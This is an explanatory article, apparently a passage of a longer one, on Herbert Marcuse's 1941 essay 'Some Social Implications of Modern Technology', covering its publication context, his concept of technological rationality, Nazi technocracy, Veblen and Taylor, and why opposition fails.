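# Herbert Marcuse's "Some Social Implications of Modern Technology" (1941)

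## What is the essay, and what does Marcuse mean by "technology"?

*Some Social Implications of Modern Technology* (1941) is an essay that the German philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1898–1979) wrote in exile in New York. In it, he argues that technology is a way of organising society as well as a set of machines. According to Marcuse, people in large-scale industry come to see efficient compliance as reasonable, an outlook he calls "technological rationality", and they lose the habit of judging society for themselves. He also holds that the same machines could free people from toil. Marcuse returned to the idea of technological rationality in later books, including his best known, *One-Dimensional Man* (1964).

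### Marcuse, the Institute and the journal issue

Marcuse came from a well-off Jewish family in Berlin and wrote his first dissertation on German novels about artists. In 1927 he read the philosopher Martin Heidegger's newly published *Being and Time*, and a year later he went to Freiburg to study with him and became his assistant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Marcuse*, the two parted in 1932 over Heidegger's growing interest in National Socialism. Marcuse saw that he could never become a professor under the Nazis and found a post at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, but he never worked there. The Institute had expected the Nazi takeover and moved its endowment to Holland, so he started at its Geneva branch and reached its new base at Columbia University in July 1934. *Reason and Revolution*, his book on Hegel and the rise of social theory,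 came out in 1941.

Abromeit points out in *Left Heideggerianism or Phenomenological Marxism?* that Marcuse began to write about technology only with this essay, and that the subject had played no part in drawing him to Heidegger in the 1920s.

The Institute's members called their approach "critical theory". Domínguez Sánchez-Pinilla, in *La teoría crítica de la tecnología y la emancipación posible*, traces it to German Marxists of the 1920s and 1930s and to the influence of the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács. Lukács used the word "reification" for the mistake of treating relations among people as things that obey fixed laws, which an individual can exploit but never change. A slump in trade, for example, then seems as far beyond human control as bad weather. Critical theorists tried to show that such arrangements have a history and that people could alter them. Earlier Marxists had applied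 this criticism to the market, and Marcuse applied it to efficiency.

Marcuse's essay grew out of his lecture "State and Individual under National Socialism", one of five public lectures on National Socialism that the Institute gave at Columbia in November and December 1941. The Institute's director, Horkheimer (1941), explains in *Preface* that the article expands the lecture into a fuller discussion of the individual in present-day society. Marcuse's colleagues A. R. L. Gurland, Franz Neumann and Otto Kirchheimer spoke on private property, the new rulers of Germany and the legal order. The economist Friedrich Pollock gave the last lecture, and its printed version, Pollock (1941), *Is National Socialism a New Order?*, lists the other four.

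It expanded a good deal. Pollock's lecture was meant to summarise the other four, and its part on the individual covers official leisure programmes, the use of sexual relations for population policy and the break-up of the family. Marcuse's essay discusses none of these. Its subject is industrial society in general, and much of its evidence comes from American writers such as the economist Thorstein Veblen and the engineer F. W. Taylor. Marcuse worked out the German material separately in a paper of June 1942, which Müller discusses at length in *Bearing Witness to the Liquidation of Western Dasein*.

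Marcuse's article appeared on pages 414–439 of volume IX, no. 3, of the Institute's journal, *Studies in Philosophy and Social Science*, the English-language continuation of its *Zeitschrift für Sozialforschung*. The other articles in the issue are Max Horkheimer's "The End of Reason", Theodor Adorno's "Veblen's Attack on Culture", Pollock's lecture and Kirchheimer's "The Legal Order of National Socialism". Although the issue is dated 1941, it cannot have appeared before March 1942, when the United States was already at war with Germany. Horkheimer dated the preface to that month, Pollock cites newspapers from February 1942, and the contents of the *Zeitschrift für Sozialforschung* (1941) list a review of Neumann's *Behemoth*, which was published in 1942.

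### Technics, technology and apparatus

Marcuse uses "technics" to mean the technical equipment of industry, transport and communication. He uses "technology" to mean a whole social process in which technics is "but a partial factor". This process includes the people who invent and tend the machines, the social groups that decide how to use them, and the habits of thought and behaviour that go with their use. A railway's track, engines and signals, for example, are technics. Its technology, in Marcuse's sense, would also include the company that sets the fares, the staff who work to the timetable and the passengers who have learned to plan their day around it.

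Marcuse uses his third term, "apparatus", in two senses. It first appears in the definition of technics, where it just means equipment. In most of the essay, it means the machines, firms and organisations of large-scale industry as a whole, as they exist in the society of his time. Large enterprises administer this apparatus, and the profit motive drives it and largely determines which goods it produces. In this wider sense, the word refers to one historical arrangement, which another could replace. Marcuse relies on this near the end of the essay, where he writes that technics hampers individuals "only insofar as they are tied to a social apparatus which perpetuates scarcity".

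With these terms Marcuse can say that technics "by itself" may promote authoritarianism or liberty, scarcity or abundance, more toil or the end of toil. Readers of his later books dispute this neutrality, which he attributes only to technics. Technology already includes the people in charge and their purposes, so it cannot be neutral in the same way. Domínguez Sánchez-Pinilla goes further and takes "technology" to mean a system of domination. Marcuse does call it an instrument of control and domination, but in the same sentence he describes it as a way of organising and perpetuating "(or changing)" social relationships, which leaves room for a technology that does not dominate. He also doesn't keep the two words strictly apart, since that sentence calls technology "the totality of instruments, devices and contrivances" of the machine age, which sounds very much like technics.

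Marcuse's definition of technology includes the people who build, run and direct the machines, so in the opening paragraph he refuses to ask how technology affects people. That question would treat them as separate from it. He reasons similarly about his main subject, the new standards of rationality and individuality that have spread through society. He counts these standards among the "determining factors" in the development of machinery and mass production, rather than simply as effects of machinery on its users or mass production on consumers. A factory owner who already thinks of work as a series of measurable motions will want a different machine from one who thinks of it as a craft, and running that machine will confirm the owner's way of thinking.

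Marcuse has trouble keeping to his rule against asking how technology affects people. A few pages later he writes that independent reasoning has changed its character "under the impact of this apparatus", and that the machine process "imposes upon men the patterns of mechanical behavior". Both statements describe effects. The first is defensible because the apparatus includes firms and managers, so the impact comes partly from people. But the second is about the machine process itself, and there Marcuse seems to return to the question he had ruled out.

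### Nazi Germany as a "terroristic technocracy"

Marcuse's first example is the Third Reich, which he calls a form of "technocracy", meaning rule by standards of technical efficiency rather than by technical experts. In Nazi Germany, according to Marcuse, "imperialistic efficiency" overrides profit and the general welfare, the traditional standards for governments and firms. The regime sustains its terror through brute force, which he regards as "foreign to technology", but also through everyday means: harder-driven labour, propaganda, the training of young people and workers, and the organisation of the state, industrial and party bureaucracies. Because all of these are arranged for the greatest efficiency, he speaks of a "terroristic technocracy". He does not attribute it to the special demands of wartime, since he considers a war economy the normal condition of National Socialism.

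Nazi Germany is a counterexample to the view that efficient mass production brings plenty and freedom of its own accord, because it is highly mechanised but lives under a dictatorship and in "continued scarcity". The example shows that technics can serve oppression. Marcuse also claims that they can equally well serve liberty, which needs a separate argument that he leaves to the end of the essay. A reader could accept everything he says about Germany and still conclude that machinery favours dictators.

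Much also depends on whether the German economy was efficient. If it was wasteful, a believer in progress can answer that the oppression went together with bad technique. Marcuse credits the regime with "the utmost efficiency in production" but gives no figures. Pollock's article in the same issue gives more detail, but his evidence is mixed. He considers Nazi economic policy "more efficient than anything known heretofore", citing full employment, controlled prices and the use of scientific management throughout public life. Yet he also calls its planning a patchwork of stopgap measures, maintains that the famous Four Year Plan does not exist, and mentions the red tape that comes with a scarcity economy. Neither article compares German output with American or British output, so "utmost efficiency" remains an assertion. For Marcuse's counterexample, however, it is enough that an advanced industrial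 country armed itself on a vast scale and kept its people at work while it terrorised them.

Domínguez Sánchez-Pinilla thinks Marcuse possibly underrates the Nazi regime's marked irrationality, and the essay gives grounds for this criticism. It mentions Jews twice, once in a remark on fascist propaganda against "Jewish capitalism" and once in a list of outsiders on whom a crowd can vent its aggression. In both places, the hatred is useful to somebody. Müller describes this as functionalism and connects it with Neumann, who treated Nazi ideology as an instrument of domination. Müller does notice Marcuse's suspicion that human beings resist complete rationalisation. But Marcuse traces the crowd's aggressive impulses to scarcity and frustration, and leaves open how the rational and the irrational fit together.

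He returned to the problem almost at once in "The New German Mentality", another paper of June 1942. There he described a mentality with a pragmatic layer of matter-of-factness, efficiency and mechanisation, and a mythological layer of paganism, racism and a cult of nature. He called their interplay the "rationalization of the irrational". Müller stresses Marcuse's argument that a technical language can bind people together only if they already share sentiments and impulses that are not technical. On this reading, the myth is both a tool of the regime and a condition of its power. Abromeit instead takes from Marcuse's wartime papers the view that most Germans went along out of cold self-preservation, without any deep attachment to Nazi ideology. The papers contain support for both readings.

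The complaint therefore applies to only part of the essay. A government can pursue mad ends by efficient means, so "terroristic technocracy" still works as a description of the regime's means. It does not explain why the regime chose the victims and wars it did. Marcuse made it sound as though nothing else needed explaining when he wrote that efficiency superseded other standards.

Marcuse makes his forecast much later in the essay, after a passage on how private, party and state bureaucracies merged under fascism. He argues that efficiency is one of the main reasons for the regime's hold over the population, and that it may also break that hold. In his view, fascism can stay in power only by tightening its restraint on society. He predicts that it will become more and more visibly unable to "develop the productive forces", a Marxist phrase for expanding a society's capacity to produce, and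 that it will fall to "that power which proves to be more efficient than fascism".

This seems to conflict with the opening pages, which describe the same regime as having the utmost efficiency. The two statements are compatible if the opening pages are about how well Germany used the industry it had, and the later statement is about how far that industry could grow under a government that needed to keep people poor and obedient. Marcuse does not make this distinction himself.

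Pollock disagreed with the forecast a few pages later in the same issue. He found no economic forces that would bring the system down from within, provided that Germany got enough raw materials and food. He thought the system's limits lay in the structure of the society the regime wanted to preserve and in the opposition of the outside world. He too expected Germany to lose the war.

Germany did lose, in 1945, to a coalition that included the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The defeat fits the prediction but does little to settle which of the two men was right. A regime that had held back its own industry would have lost such a war, but so might a well-run one that was short of oil and faced much larger enemies. Confirming Marcuse's reasoning would require evidence that German production fell behind because of the restraints the dictatorship imposed.

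### The dispute over state capitalism

This disagreement reflected a larger quarrel in the Institute about what kind of economy Nazi Germany had. Pollock called it "state capitalism". He granted that private property still existed and that big business made enormous profits, but argued that profits no longer directed the flow of capital. Even the strongest firms had lost the right to start a business where returns were highest or to stop unprofitable production. Command had replaced the market, and such decisions now depended on a compromise among four ruling groups: big business, the army, the party and the bureaucracy. Pollock added that Germany was not yet a fully developed case, but was closer to this model than to any older form of capitalism.

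Neumann, whose *Behemoth* is the main statement of the opposing view, held that Germany still had a capitalist economy dominated by large private monopolies. According to Scheuerman (2023), in *The Frankfurt School*, Horkheimer quickly endorsed Pollock's thesis and Adorno drew on it too, while Kirchheimer and Marcuse joined Neumann in opposing it, with Neumann leading. Abromeit separates the two sides less sharply. He presents technological rationality as Marcuse's own contribution to the debate and says that Marcuse analysed technology as part of a shift from liberal to monopoly and then to state capitalism, which is close to Pollock's account. But he also shows that Marcuse built on *Behemoth* in his wartime analyses of Germany.

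The essay never uses the term "state capitalism". On whose interests the regime served, Marcuse sides with Neumann. He writes that fascism operates in the interest of the German industrialists, and that the wish to realise the interests of large-scale enterprise efficiently was among the strongest motives for turning economic control into totalitarian political control. He also disagrees with Pollock in his forecast. On how the system works from day to day, he is much nearer to Pollock, who also wrote of an all-embracing "technical rationality" and thought that profit had given way to other standards. Marcuse did not settle the matter in his June 1942 paper on state and individual either. Müller reports that he describes the state there as the executive organ of imperialist economic interests, and then writes that political expansion must supersede economic expansion.

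## How does independent reason turn into compliance?

Marcuse answers this question with a history. He begins with how middle-class thinkers described the individual in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and ends with employees who consider it reasonable to do whatever the organisation requires.

### The older ideal and the free market

In the older picture, people can discover by their own thinking which ways of life would best develop human abilities, and society owes them the freedom to think and then to act on their conclusions. Marcuse calls this outlook "individualistic rationality". Its principle is the pursuit of rational self-interest, meaning what a person would pursue after judging the existing rules, which other people made. Immediate self-interest, by contrast, is whatever benefits a person under those rules. A seventeenth-century apprentice, for example, had an immediate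 interest in attending the official church, because his master expected it. If he read the Bible for himself and decided that the church was wrong, his rational interest lay in leaving it.

Reasoning of this kind set people against their society. As long as false standards governed life, anyone who followed reason had to stay watchful and reject whatever they could not rationally justify, so individualism was a principle of "permanent unrest and opposition". Marcuse illustrates this with an image from John Milton, the English poet who attacked the licensing of books in *Areopagitica* (1644). Deceivers have cut the virgin Truth into a thousand pieces and scattered them, and her friends gather them up, as the goddess Isis searched for the body of Osiris. They will not find every piece before the Second Coming, so no authority is entitled to end the search before then. Meanwhile they keep looking,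 and join each new piece to the ones they already have.

People who reasoned independently needed a society in which their success depended largely on their own work, and liberals believed that free competition provided one. A clockmaker who designed, built and sold his own clocks could see his judgement in them, and his customers confirmed it by buying them. But competition also favoured the firms with the most mechanised equipment. New tools and processes gave these firms more power, until weaker competitors fell under the control of a few giant enterprises and the clockmaker became a factory employee. In Marcuse's account, competition thus eliminated the independent producers who had justified it.

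Marcuse adds that the way these enterprises produce and distribute goods for profit affects "the entire rationality" of the people they serve. He makes this step quickly. Concentration explains why the clockmaker lost his business, but not why he would come to think differently, when he might simply hate the factory.

Marcuse also writes as though most people had once enjoyed the freedom of the independent producer, but servants, farm labourers and most women never had it. He is comparing what philosophers once hoped for with what workers did in his own day, which makes the decline look steeper than it was. Near the end of the essay he concedes that a related doctrine, that people develop a self by working and owning property, "did not correspond to the facts", though he thinks it contained a truth.

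### Efficiency as the new standard

Marcuse begins his explanation of the change in thinking with how people measure performance. A traditional clockmaker could judge a clock by his own idea of a good one. In a factory, somebody else decides how many movements he should assemble in an hour and to what tolerance. Marcuse calls performance measured this way "standardized efficiency" and distinguishes it from achievement, which is complete in the work itself, whether or not anyone recognises it. Efficiency is a "rewarded performance" and counts only for its value to the apparatus, his term for large-scale industry as it now exists. A beautiful clock that took twice the permitted time is therefore still an achievement, even though it fails the factory's standard.

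The efficient worker still chooses, but only the means. He may find a quicker way to fit a spring, but he did not decide that speed was the goal. Once people think of rationality this way, individualistic rationality has become "technological rationality". Abromeit defines it provisionally as the belief that the coordinated apparatus of production itself embodies reason. If it does, a person can be reasonable just by fitting in.

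Marcuse bases his portrait of the compliant individual partly on the work of Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic of technology. He takes from Mumford the term "objective personality", meaning someone who has learned to transfer all spontaneity to the machinery he serves. Differences in talent and insight then become different amounts of skill and training, which a manager can combine as the job demands.

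More of the argument comes from Thorstein Veblen. *ヘルベルト・マルクーゼにおける技術論の構想* (馬渡 [Mawatari], 2015) traces most of the Veblen quotations to the chapter on machine industry in *The Instinct of Workmanship* (1914). Veblen describes the factory worker there as an attendant who keeps pace with the machine and helps out where its work is incomplete. The ideal machine would be fully automatic. The attendant's work calls for people who grasp facts quickly and in fairly exact quantities, and who don't attribute wills or moods to things. A boiler attendant, for example, needs to read the pressure gauge, not imagine that the boiler is in a bad temper. Veblen calls this attitude "matter-of-factness" and thinks that machine work trains it.

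Marcuse accepts the description but objects that matter-of-factness is much older than the factory. Ancient materialists, the physicists who fought religious censorship, and the revolutionary thinkers of the Enlightenment all had it. They studied the facts of nature to master them, and the facts of society to change those that no longer met human needs. The compliance is new, because people are now guided by the facts of the machine process, which already looks like reason in physical form and so seems to need no further judging.

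### The motorist and the highway

Marcuse illustrates this compliance with the example of a man driving to a distant place. The driver picks his route from highway maps, on which towns, lakes and mountains appear as obstacles to get around. Signs give him instructions and even point out beautiful views and historic sites. There is a car park where the view is widest. Billboards show him when to stop for "the pause that refreshes", a Coca-Cola slogan. Marcuse admits that all this is "for his benefit, safety and comfort", and that others have done the driver's thinking for him, "perhaps for the better".

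In Marcuse's example, a driver chooses to make a trip, where to go and which of the available routes to take. Engineers, officials and advertisers have already decided where the roads go, what they avoid, where it is convenient to stop and what deserves a look. He could ignore the map and find his own way across country, but he would arrive late and tired, might have an accident, and would gain nothing except having done it himself. Marcuse therefore says that someone who insisted on his freedom of action here would become "a crank". The driver follows directions because he has compared the alternatives and correctly judged them to be worse, not because anyone has threatened or deceived him.

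The example of the driver shows well how compliance can feel like intelligence, but it shows a loss of independence less convincingly. The driver chose his own destination, while the goal of Marcuse's efficient individual comes from somebody else. People have always relied on others for things they have no time to work out, and letting engineers choose the road may even leave a driver free to think about something more important. The example supports the larger claim only if the habit of following directions spreads from roads to matters such as wages and laws, where people ought to ask who set the goal. Marcuse says that it does spread, from factories to offices, schools, assemblies and entertainment, but the example is no evidence of that.

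Marcuse also chose a case in which a lone rebel is bound to look silly. Residents who campaign together against the billboards, or vote against the route, are not cranks. Yet he concludes from the example that "all protest is senseless", which would include the residents' protest. Later he writes more narrowly that "individual protest and liberation" appear irrational, and the example of the motorist supports at most this claim.

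### Scientific management and affection for machines

A factory worker who follows directions has a boss whose interests may differ from his own. Marcuse therefore turns to scientific management, F. W. Taylor's system for studying work and prescribing the best way to do it. He calls the scheme "streamlined autocracy", while the exposition of it that he quotes calls it a democracy such as industry has never seen. According to the exposition, the government of fact and law will replace "the rule of force and opinion". A code of laws that has to satisfy both manager and workman will settle complaints, rather than the opinion of either. The scheme ends with a demand to develop the workers' individuality.

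The passage itself supports his suspicion, because it leaves the handling of every protest to people "on the management side", who also do the measuring. They can time how long it takes to load a barrow, but how many barrows a man should load in a day and how much of the gain should go to him are questions of fairness that a stopwatch can't settle. When a manager presents his answer to them as one more measurement, a workman who disagrees seems to be disputing a fact.

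Taylor's own book, *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), has the same structure. Taylor founds his system on the conviction that the true interests of employers and employees are "one and the same", because the workman can have high wages while the employer has low labour costs. If that were true, any protest would be a mistake. In the introduction, Taylor also hopes readers will see that his principles apply with equal force to homes, farms, churches, universities and government departments. This supports Marcuse's claim that some people wanted factory standards to govern the rest of life, but it doesn't show that those standards came to do so.

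Taylor's programme doesn't show that workers believed it, either. Taylor acknowledged that most of the people who doubted him thought the interests of workers and employers were necessarily opposed. Marcuse needs another reason why workers would accept the arrangement, and he finds one in their feelings. Machines that make it easier for people to deal with one another, he writes, also "intercept and absorb their libido", Freud's term for the energy of sexual desire and love, and draw it away from the one area in which a person is free of society. Marcuse says the average man hardly cares for any living being as intensely and persistently as he cares for his car. The more lovingly people attend to their rationalised work, the less they can imagine it being organised differently.

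This would explain why people lose their independence without feeling that they have lost anything, but it is the least supported step in the essay. Marcuse gives no evidence about what car owners feel, and his remark about the average man sounds more like a joke than a finding. Cars have also given many young couples somewhere to be alone, which is the kind of freedom from society that he thinks machines take away.

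Marcuse also cites philosophers of individualism, who he believes sensed what was coming. The psychologist and philosopher William James declared his hatred of "bigness and greatness in all their forms". Alexis de Tocqueville described individualism as a calm feeling that leads citizens to withdraw into a circle of family and friends and leave society to itself, and Benjamin Constant thought that modern liberty should consist in the peaceful enjoyment of private independence. Marcuse concludes that the free soul, which had once attacked external authority, came to serve as a refuge from it. The quotations do show a retreat, but Constant and Tocqueville wrote in the first half of the nineteenth century, before the giant enterprises that are supposed to have made independent reasoning pointless, so something besides large-scale industry must have contributed to it.

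### Is this technological determinism?

Marcuse rejects technological determinism at the outset. This is the view that the development of machines fixes how people live and think, whoever owns the machines. His remark that the machine process "imposes" mechanical behaviour sounds determinist, but it comes in a passage about the difference between a cause and how people experience it. He grants that the force acting on people is external, and names competitive standards as well as the machine process. But people do not feel it as "some hostile and foreign force", he argues, because they give up their liberty to what looks like reason.

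Many readers have nevertheless taken Marcuse for a determinist. 馬渡 cites the philosopher Douglas Kellner's list of critics who did so, which includes Claus Offe, Langdon Winner and Morton Schoolman. Schoolman's criticism is the most searching, though it concerns Marcuse's theory of technology in general. He asks what an individual would have to be like for technological reason to dominate them completely, and complains that Marcuse never considers how large social structures affect the mind.

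Against this, 馬渡 draws on Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology who studied with Marcuse. Feenberg argues that Marcuse tied technical domination to the organisation of society and denied that technology has a single essence. On this reading, a different social system could rebuild technology to play a different role. Feenberg also says Marcuse imagined a future technology that would respect its objects and even recognise nature as another subject. 馬渡 concludes that Marcuse made room for human agency and hoped to use technology to overcome the conflict between people, nature and technology. Abromeit similarly holds that social and historical factors are ultimately decisive in Marcuse's theory.

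The 1941 essay bears out the part of this reply that concerns society. Marcuse says that the rationality of the machine process has "a definite social content", since what is technically expedient is at the same time what is profitable for large firms. He also borrows from Veblen an account of why firms adopt machines. When one competitor gains a technical advantage, the others must acquire it "on pain of defeat", so that invention becomes the mother of necessity. The pressure in this account comes from rivalry between firms. Take away the rivalry, and the same invention would compel nobody. (The idea of nature as a subject has no counterpart in the essay.)

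Feenberg gives machines a larger part in *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, which attributes to Marcuse the view that the machine is not only a tool for suppressing individuality but also the basis of new types of suppression that would be impossible without it. This is not determinism if the machine only makes such suppression possible. But Feenberg also uses the word "destined", which is harder to reconcile with the idea that another society could rebuild the technology.

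The reply is mostly about technology, so it doesn't answer Schoolman's question, which is about people. One can believe that society shapes its machines and also that workers cannot resist them once they are running. Marcuse comes close to this view when he writes that "there is no room for autonomy" and that everything cooperates to channel people's instincts, desires and thoughts into the apparatus. Later in the essay he writes that everyone who faces fascist barbarism knows what freedom means and is aware of the irrationality in the prevailing rationality. If so, the apparatus had not absorbed people's thinking, and he needed to say what had escaped it.

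### The evidence, and the dispute over Veblen

Marcuse supports his argument with quotations, the example of an imaginary motorist and his own observations. He doesn't interview workers, study a particular factory or compare similar machines under different owners. Such a comparison would be the natural way to separate the influence of the machinery from that of the firm. Some of the sources he quotes also had a stake in their claims. For example, he agrees with a work of industrial psychology that people's dispositions are "quite dependable reaction patterns". But employers wanted dependable workers, and psychologists who promised to help them had good reason to find people dependable.

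Events in American industry also seem to count against Marcuse. In the winter of 1936–37, car workers in Flint, Michigan, occupied General Motors plants for six weeks, in one of the most mechanised industries in the world. They plainly did not regard protest as irrational. Marcuse could reply that they wanted union recognition and better terms from the apparatus, not to replace it. He does say that technological rationality marks even the "manifold forms of protest and rebellion". But this reply could be made about almost any protest. If both obedience and strikes confirm the theory, Marcuse has to specify what conduct would count against it.

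In *Critical Theory and Institutional Economics*, Simich and Tilman (1980) raise a separate objection to Marcuse's use of Veblen. As 馬渡 reports their argument, Marcuse and Veblen both thought that workers had come to serve machines, but they disagreed about what would follow. Veblen believed that machine work could make people more secular and egalitarian, and eventually socialist, while Marcuse thought mechanisation could lead to domination as well as liberation. Marcuse's account also implies that Veblen did not distinguish the technical skill of fitting means to ends from the critical ability to judge the existing order. Simich and Tilman answer that Veblen had connected mechanisation with authoritarian rule and knew that socialism would need critical thought.

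This complaint is fairer about what Marcuse leaves out than about what he says outright, since he never accuses Veblen of confusing the two abilities. Someone who knew Veblen only from this essay's passages on machine work would conclude that he thought it trained workers to be docile, and would not guess that he expected the same training to turn them against their employers.

馬渡 thinks Marcuse and Veblen were closer than this, and suggests that Marcuse's ideal individual was a craftsman of the kind Veblen admired. Marcuse's statement that achievement is complete "in the work itself" fits this reading. Marcuse also says people's surroundings channel their "instincts" into the apparatus. 馬渡 takes these to be Veblen's instinct of workmanship, but a few lines later Marcuse writes about libido, which points to Freud. Milton's searchers don't fit the craftsman reading either, because they are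 looking for truth and not making anything.

Veblen and Marcuse disagree about where matter-of-factness leads, and this matters more than whether Marcuse read Veblen correctly. A worker who believes only what he can measure may well stop believing in the divine right of factory owners, as Veblen expected. Marcuse answers that the same worker will also distrust talk of freedom, which he can't measure either, and will see that the factory works. The evidence in 1941 favoured Marcuse, at least in Germany, where decades of machine industry and a large socialist movement had not prevented a dictatorship. But that does not show that matter-of-factness was to blame. The movement's defeat may have had more to do with its leaders, organisations and aims than with what its members learned at their machines.

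## Why does opposition fail, and how could technics still serve freedom?

The German socialist movement had millions of supporters in 1933 but failed to stop Hitler. Marcuse argues that opposition in the industrial countries had already weakened from within, as its ideas became widely shared and its organisations came to resemble the firms they fought. He then looks for something in large-scale industry that could serve freedom instead.

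### Technological and critical truth

Milton's searchers could fit the pieces of Truth together because the pieces all came from one body. Marcuse argues that this single truth has since split in two. One part, which he calls "technological truth", is whatever holds good for running the apparatus, such as rules about business methods, effective organisation and fair play. Experience confirms these rules, because a manager who ignores them may go bankrupt and a worker who ignores them may lose his job. But people can follow them all their lives without asking what the apparatus is for.

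Critical truth comes from the principles of autonomy that individualistic society declared self-evident. "Critical rationality" means judging society by these principles and condemning injustice "in the name of individualistic society's own ideology". If a firm can keep its staff at a certain wage and would only lose money by paying more, that is a technological truth. Someone who asks how free workers are when they must accept that wage or go hungry is judging the firm by a liberty that the country claims to guarantee.

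Marcuse calls the relation between technological and critical truth a difficult problem and sets it aside, but he makes two qualifications. First, the two overlap. An engineer's knowledge of how to run a power station with fewer people would still be true in a free society, which could use it to shorten everyone's hours. Second, critical ideas can become technological ones. His example is inalienable rights, which people often interpreted in favour of efficiency and the concentration of power. In 1791, for instance, the French National Assembly banned workers' associations on the ground that each person should be free to make his own contract. Labourers and employers then had the same right to bargain individually, which favoured employers.

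Non-socialists also put socialist ideas to their own uses. Fascists redirected the labour movement's attacks on capitalism at "Jewish capitalism" and "Western plutocracy", which drew attention away from German industrialists. They also used economic analysis to persuade those industrialists that fascism would serve them. In other countries, competing business groups used the criticism of capitalism against one another, governments used it to expose monopolies, and it even appeared in speeches to manufacturers' associations. Marcuse thinks this familiarity blunted the ideas. He writes that critical concepts keep their "truth value" only if they direct the full realisation of the possibilities they describe.

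Taken literally, this is hard to accept, since whether monopolies raise prices does not depend on who says so or why. Marcuse probably means that the statement no longer moves anyone to act. His cases also differ more than he allows. A fascist who blames "Jewish capitalism" has replaced a claim about an economic system with a lie about a people, whereas a government that exposes a monopoly leaves the original claim intact and may act on it, as Marcuse hopes later in the essay.

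### How opposition joins the apparatus

Marcuse gives two main reasons why critical thought lost its influence. The first is the growth of the apparatus, which turned outside compulsion into self-control. A worker on an assembly line does not need a foreman to tell him to hurry if a delay at his station holds up everyone after him. He watches his own pace, and his workmates watch it too. Each person behaves sensibly, yet together they carry out a plan somebody else made for profit. In Europe, Marcuse says, physical force supplemented this self-control.

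The second reason opposition fails is that much of it joined the apparatus "without losing the title of the opposition". Marcuse's American example is the American Federation of Labor (A.F. of L.), made up largely of craft unions. He quotes Veblen, who called it "one of the Vested Interests" and a business organisation for keeping prices up and supply down. The quotation comes from *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), where Veblen asks whether something like the Russian Revolution could happen in America. Veblen expected nothing of the kind from the unions and thought the outcome depended on the technicians, who alone knew how to run the industrial system. Marcuse accepts Veblen's verdict on the unions, but his later remarks on technocracy show that he does not share Veblen's faith in technicians.

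Marcuse says the same holds for the labour bureaucracies of the leading European countries. In his account, workers in giant enterprises could hope to defend their interests only through giant organisations of their own, so opposition groups became mass parties, and their leaders became officials with budgets, staffs and memberships to protect. A strike that might destroy the organisation then looked irresponsible, even if it served the organisation's original aim. Robert Michels had described a similar process among the German Social Democrats in *Political Parties* (1911). Marcuse calls the process apparently inevitable and does not accuse the leaders of treachery. He says he is discussing what became of labour's ideas, not whether the policy was expedient.

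His American evidence was twenty years old, however. By 1941 the A.F. of L. had a rival, the Congress of Industrial Organizations (C.I.O.), which recruited the mass-production workers whom the craft unions had neglected. The car workers who occupied the plants in Flint belonged to it. The movement Veblen had dismissed had produced a militant new branch, which Marcuse does not mention. But in December 1941 the leaders of both federations promised not to strike during the war, roughly as Marcuse would have predicted.

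### Crowds and classes

Many writers feared an uprising of the masses, which one might hope for if organisations can't be trusted. Turner's *Democratic Surround* describes a dread of mass industrial society going back to the late nineteenth century, when people in Europe and the United States worried that it fractured the mind and led to collective fits of irrational violence. Marcuse quotes a theorist of crowds who similarly holds that isolated people cannot help thinking, but that in a crowd they stop thinking, feel united with those around them and lose all connection with their former state of mind.

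Marcuse accepts some of this description, but he denies that a crowd ends people's isolation and argues that, under authoritarian rule, it makes that isolation complete. Competition had taught people to look after themselves, and standardised work had removed many of the differences between them. In the crowd, each person becomes "the standardized subject of brute self-preservation". In a run on a bank, for example, the people pushing towards the counter are rivals because they all want the same thing. Such people can act together without forming a community. They want a larger share of the existing order, and they take out their frustration on weaker competitors and outsiders.

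Marcuse argues that job training fits people to a task that already exists and makes them "replaceable at short notice". Employers' interest in the "human side" of their staff does not change this, in his view. It gives employees a feeling of developing themselves while they carry out duties that someone else designed.

The bank run is a favourable example for Marcuse, though. People in crowds also march, fight and sometimes die for a cause, and self-preservation poorly explains why someone would charge a line of police. The theorist whom Marcuse corrects can at least account for the elation people feel in a crowd. Marcuse could answer that people who share only their frustration are easily carried away, but he would then need more than self-interest to explain why.

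Marcuse contrasts the crowd with a class in Marx's sense. The proletariat is a class because of its position in production, its mature consciousness, and a common interest that its members understand. They act together because they have thought about their situation and reached the same conclusion. Marcuse points out that individualists and Marxists both expect a rational society to come from the independent decisions of free people. A class of this kind therefore needs critical rationality before it can free anyone.

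### Exchangeable work and bureaucracy

Marcuse thinks technological and critical rationality seem to converge at one point. Standardised work leads to a "democratization of functions", in which people can increasingly exchange jobs, including those at the top. In an insurance office, for example, the clerks and the head of department might use the same forms and risk tables, so a clerk could learn the head's job with some training. If he never gets the chance, it may be because he could not afford the training or because the owners prefer one of their own. The hierarchy then rests on "inherited power" and access to education, and less and less on differences in ability.

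Marcuse extends the argument to engineers and other experts. He admits that the gap between those who design production and everyone else becomes more visible every day, especially in a war economy, but says the division of power does more to maintain this gap than the division of work. An expert in a large firm gives orders as well as advice, and people obey him partly because he has the firm's authority.

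Abromeit counts this exchangeability of functions as one of two liberating tendencies in the essay, alongside the reduction of necessary labour, which he considers more important. Exchangeability is also the more doubtful of the two. A bridge engineer needs years of study, so a crane driver could not replace her next week, even if anyone could have studied engineering. Opening a post to everyone also doesn't remove its power. Generals still command privates in an army that promotes privates to general on merit. Marcuse has a good argument against people who defend inequality by pointing to natural talent, but he needs a further step to show that the inequality would disappear.

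Marcuse does explain why it had not disappeared. Specialisation is compatible with democratic work as long as people can move between specialities and learn how they fit together. Firms prevent this when they fix each worker in one line of jobs. A clerk who handles only fire claims knows little about the rest of the office, so someone above him has to coordinate the work. Bureaucracy does this coordinating, and Marcuse cites the sociologist Max Weber, who called it the universal companion of modern mass democracy. As in Taylor's scheme, impersonal rules make it harder to notice whose interests they serve.

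Marcuse does not conclude that all bureaucracy is bad. When a private bureaucracy grows, it widens the gap between work that many people could direct and the few who actually direct it. A public bureaucracy can narrow that gap if the people set it up and control it democratically. It can protect them from special interests and conserve what corporations waste. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which the United States government founded in 1933 to control floods, restore farmland and supply cheap electricity, was the sort of agency that might fit this description. If everyone could become a member of the administration, Marcuse writes, society would pass from hierarchical bureaucracy to "technical self-administration". (This belief in democratic reform surprised the editors who reprinted the essay in 1978.)

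Marcuse says very little about how the control would work, and mentions no elections to offices, workers' councils or rotation of posts. A clerk in a government department also has a superior, and may know no more about the whole than a clerk in an insurance company.

### Technocrats and managers

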